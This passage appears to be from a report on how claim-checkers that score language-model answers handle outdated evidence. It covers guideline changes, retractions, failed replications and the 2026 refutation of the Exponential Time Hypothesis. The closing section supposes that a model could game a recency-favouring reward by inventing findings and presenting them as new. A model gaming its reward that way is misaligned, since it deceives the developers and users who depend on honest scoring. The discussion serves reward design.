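| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 42.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 35.4 |

Six of the eight models matched the earlier verdicts better than the latest ones. Vladika and colleagues see this as a sign that models memorize outdated knowledge, but the evidence is weak because the models scored close to chance against both sets of verdicts. They gave the outdated label 32 to 41 percent of the time, and random guessing among the three labels would give it about 33 percent of the time.

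Vladika and colleagues counted how often each review's title appears in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. They found that older reviews appear more often, because they have had longer to spread across the web. This is a better reason to expect models to favor older conclusions, and a checker that judges claims from memory would have the same bias.

### When the model has the new guideline

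The models in that test date from 2023 to early 2025. In October 2026, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested newer ones on 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. They designed three conditions:

- **Closed-book:** the model receives only the clinical topic.
- **Prior-only:** it also receives the old recommendation and its year.
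- **Full-evidence:** it receives the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, and has to update the recommendation.

The main results come from the full-evidence condition, which is the easiest because the model doesn't have to recall or look up anything. GPT-5 graded the answers. The table shows four of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Included every important part of the change |
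|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

The models seldom repeated the outdated advice. Qwen3 4B included outdated content in only 5.9 percent of its answers. Prompting it to prioritize the newer evidence lowered that share to 4.3 percent and raised clinical correctness to 82.6 percent, but the share of complete answers rose only from 58.5 to 59.3 percent. Common errors included omitting a qualifier, stating the recommendation too strongly or too weakly, and applying it to the wrong patients. Longer recommendations were less likely to be restated completely, so some of the incompleteness is probably due to the detail lost in any short restatement.

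Two physicians assessed 300 of Qwen3 4B's answers and judged 144 incomplete. Of these, 61 were also clinically wrong, while the other 83 were still consistent with the new guideline.

Claim precision doesn't measure omissions, and rewarding similar wording wouldn't help much. Qwen3 4B's answer was closer in wording to the new recommendation than the old recommendation was in 90 percent of cases, but far fewer answers were complete.

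Outdated content was most common when the new guideline adjusted an existing recommendation. It appeared in 10.7 percent of answers when the strength or certainty had changed and in 3.0 percent when the recommendation was entirely new. A checker could therefore compare the strength of the advice and the patients it covers in the old and new versions.

### Whether models know about retractions

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether each paper had been retracted. The models ran offline, so they couldn't look up the answer. All the papers had attracted a lot of attention online, and their journals had retracted them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

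| Model | Retracted papers it called retracted | Retracted papers it missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

The three models largely missed the same retracted papers, and all three missed 125 of the 161. Asking several models would therefore add little protection. Less famous retractions would presumably be even harder to recall.

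When the models judged a large set of ordinary articles from their titles and abstracts, they wrongly called an article retracted only 28 times in about 48,800 answers. But retractions are also rare. If one paper in 1,000 is retracted, a model that catches 18 percent of retractions would flag 18 retracted papers and about 57 sound ones in every 100,000, so about three quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

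The models also invented reasons for retractions. One produced a detailed retraction notice, with a journal, a volume and a list of plagiarized sources, for a paper that no journal had retracted. The models couldn't identify bad papers by reading them either. When asked whether published articles contained clear methodological errors, they answered yes for most articles in every journal tested, and Gemma 3 answered yes for nearly all.

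The models did much better when the text itself marked an article as retracted. Three articles in the ordinary set turned out to be retracted and had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles. Given the full text, the three models recognized the retractions in eight of nine cases.

### What a retraction lookup catches and misses

Before using a paper as evidence, a checker can look up its identifier in a database of retractions, such as the one run by the news site Retraction Watch. If the paper is listed, the checker discards it and judges the claim on the remaining evidence. This takes one database query per paper and doesn't depend on the model's memory.

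The lookup can miss a retracted paper if the checker has an archived copy without an identifier. It also can't flag a flawed paper before the journal acts, and many are never retracted.

A retracted trial can also remain in a review's pooled results. Suppose a review pools three trials of a drug, each with a standard error of 0.15. One reports a log risk ratio of −0.60, and the other two report −0.10 each. The journal then retracts the trial that reported −0.60.

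| Trials in the analysis | Log risk ratio | Risk ratio (95 percent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All three | −0.27 | 0.77 (0.65 to 0.91) |
| The two that remain | −0.10 | 0.90 (0.73 to 1.11) |

If a review includes a retracted trial but hasn't itself been retracted, a lookup on the review finds no problem and the checker still returns "support". To catch this, the checker would have to look up every trial in the review and repeat the calculation without the retracted one.

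The reason for a retraction also affects whether the paper can still count as evidence. A paper with invented data is worthless as evidence, but a journal may also retract a paper with sound measurements because of problems with authorship or consent. When a database entry gives only the paper's status, the checker can't tell which case applies, so ignoring the paper is the safer default.

### Findings that fail to replicate

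An honest, current, unretracted paper can still report an effect that isn't there. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, completed in 2021, repeated 50 experiments from 23 prominent papers. For positive results, the median effect was 85 percent smaller in the repeated experiments than in the originals. The more recent SCORE project tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioral sciences, and about half replicated.

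These rates show that support from a single paper is weaker evidence than the word "support" suggests, but they don't mean that half of all published claims are false. The projects covered particular fields, and a replication can fail because it was too small or differed from the original in some important way.

A simple calculation shows why published findings can be unreliable without anyone cheating. Let *h* be the share of tested ideas that are true, *w* the chance that a study detects a true effect, and *a* the chance that it reports an effect that doesn't exist. Among studies that report an effect, the share that are right is

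*hw* / (*hw* + (1 − *h*)*a*)

If one idea in five is true, with *w* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.05, this gives 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75. Even if a checker read every abstract perfectly, a quarter of the claims it marked "support" would be false.

Now suppose another team repeats one of these studies with a 90 percent chance of detecting a true effect. If the replication succeeds, the probability that the claim is true rises from 0.75 to 0.98. If it fails, the probability falls to

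(0.75 × 0.10) / (0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.95) = 0.24

So a failed replication should greatly lower a claim's score, but "refuted" would be too strong on this evidence alone.

Developers could also use these probabilities as targets for a confidence reward: 0.75 for an unrepeated study, 0.98 for a replicated one and 0.24 for one that failed to replicate. They would have to estimate the values for each field.

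### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Computer science had an abrupt change of this kind in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^*n* steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some constant *c* above zero.

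OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, with a computer-checked proof, and Anthropic then released its own. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's running time grows like

*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

With logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, this is 0.66*n* when *n* is 2^100 and 0.02*n* when *n* is 2^1,000,000. The fraction keeps falling toward zero, so no constant *c* can satisfy the hypothesis.

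Hundreds of older papers, perhaps thousands, assume ETH to show that other problems are hard. A typical theorem is that if ETH holds, finding the largest clique (a group of points that are all connected to each other) in a network of *n* points takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some *c* above zero. The table shows what has happened to this and related claims.

| Claim | Status now | Likely verdict from older abstracts |
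|---|---|---|
| If ETH holds, finding the largest clique takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps | True | Support |
| Finding the largest clique takes at least 2^(*cn*) steps | False | Support |
| An algorithm solves 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps for every *c* above zero, once *n* is large enough | True | Refute |

The theorem that finding cliques is hard if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds stays true even if ETH is false, because the proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the assumption. But the theorem then gives no reason to think that finding cliques is hard. An extractor that drops "if ETH holds" turns a true theorem into a false claim that old abstracts will seem to support.

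In the third row, the checker penalizes the correct new statement. A new claim on an unstudied subject would probably get NEI because the search finds nothing, but one that overturns a common assumption can get "refute" because the search finds many papers built on that assumption.

### Why one correction isn't enough

Marking papers wrong just because they assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) would create new errors. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the old results survive in a slightly weaker form. For many problems, only the exponent in the published bound has to change. The replacement assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), dates from 1990 and implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*^(1−*ε*)) steps for any fixed *ε* above zero. The new algorithms are not that fast, so SH is still open.

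Other problems need separate verdicts. Cluster Editing asks whether adding or removing at most *k* connections can turn a network into separate groups whose members are all directly connected to each other. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen conjectured that it has an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than exponentially in *k*. Researchers refuted the conjecture by assuming ETH, so the question reopened when ETH was disproved. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) then proved that such an algorithm exists. Within weeks, the right verdict on the conjecture changed from "refuted if ETH holds" to "open" and then to "supported".

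It is still unknown whether some problems have faster algorithms. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) discusses several whose solution must be a connected part of a network. The refutation of ETH doesn't establish faster algorithms for these problems, because the usual way to translate them into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the new algorithm to help.

A checker also has to distinguish the theorem from claims about practical speed. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that even improved algorithms of Anthropic's type bring no gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. An answer would be wrong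 to say that companies can now solve large scheduling problems faster because of this result.

The same paper notes that the refutations also disprove another conjecture, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis, though neither company's paper mentions this. Until someone wrote this down, a checker could have found both companies' papers and still returned "not enough information" (NEI) on a claim that followed from them.

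### Dated verdicts

A verdict should carry the date of the evidence behind it. For the benefit claim in the example answer, the checker could store this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Long-term antibiotics may modestly reduce repeat urinary infections in children who have had one, compared with placebo or no treatment |
| Verdict | Support |
| Source | 2019 Cochrane review |
| Evidence collected up to | July 2018 |
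| Check again if | Cochrane updates the review, a large new trial appears, or a journal retracts one of the included trials |

As of late 2026, the evidence behind the verdict is more than eight years old, so the checker should look for a newer review before using the verdict as a reward.

Dates help even when a statement is still literally true. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page on a website of open problems, states that no algorithm of the new kind exists unless ETH fails. That is correct, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no such algorithm exists. The page's verification date, August 10, 2026, shows that it predates the refutation of ETH.

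A checker should record which version of a paper it used, because authors sometimes revise papers online. Brunner and colleagues describe a paper Pasin Manurangsi had posted years earlier, with a result based on the exponential time hypothesis. On October 27, 2026, a day after OpenAI's announcement, Manurangsi posted a new version based on a weaker assumption. A checker that stores only the paper's identifier or the date of its first version could confuse the two.

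Dated verdicts also let developers separate two kinds of error in a model that answers from memory. A model whose wrong answer matches the verdict from before its training data ended needs newer information, while an answer that matches neither the old verdict nor the new one has another cause.

### Re-scoring stored training data

Training programs often store verdicts to save time, as Baichuan's does. If 4 percent of stored verdicts go out of date each year, about 12 percent (1 − 0.96³) will be wrong after three years. A model trained on these wrong verdicts loses credit for correct answers and is rewarded for outdated ones, which makes it more likely to give the outdated answers.

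To save work, a checker can store which papers each verdict depends on and recheck only the affected claims when a journal retracts a paper or Cochrane updates a review. The record should also include assumptions, such as the exponential time hypothesis. But this method can't detect a new study that none of the stored papers mention, so the checker also has to repeat its searches from time to time.

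Corrected scores don't change a model that has already learned the old answer. The model needs further training, or it needs to be given the new paper when it answers. *SCIENCEMETER* (2025) compared five ways to update models with computer science papers. Averaged over two models and two tasks, the best method for preserving existing knowledge kept 85.9 percent of it. The highest share of new claims learned was 71.7 percent, with a different method. When the larger, 32-billion-parameter model had to judge claims, putting the new abstract in the prompt worked better than further training. Both models are old, so the figures may be too low for current ones, but training on new findings can still damage correct older knowledge.

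### The cost of trusting recency too much

A newer paper isn't necessarily a better summary of the trials, so the simplest remedy, trusting the newest paper, is unreliable. In the antibiotics example, it would lead the checker to prefer the 2022 expert consensus, which suggests that preventive antibiotics have no effect on recurrence, to the 2019 Cochrane review only because the consensus is newer.

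It is safer to treat a new version of a review as replacing the old one, and a new study as adding to the existing evidence. Suppose earlier trials give a pooled log risk ratio of −0.25 with a standard error of 0.087, and a small new trial reports +0.05 with a standard error of 0.20. Trusting only the new trial would change the estimate from a 22 percent reduction in risk to a 5 percent increase. Pooling all the trials gives a risk ratio of 0.82, with a confidence interval of 0.70 to 0.96, so the new result weakens the earlier conclusion but doesn't reverse it.

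New papers have also had the least time to fail a replication or be retracted. How long a checker should wait depends on the field. A computer can check a formal proof immediately, and then a person only has to confirm that the checked statement means what people think it means. Szeider examined the statement in OpenAI's proof and found it correct, though its bound was slightly weaker than the paper's. A surprising result from a clinical trial, by contrast, may need years of further trials.

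A reward that favors recent findings would also be easy to exploit. If the checker excuses every claim that is too new for the index, a model can invent a finding and present it as new. The program should leave a new claim out of the score only if the answer identifies a paper, proof or dataset that the checker can open. Otherwise, the claim should count as unsupported.
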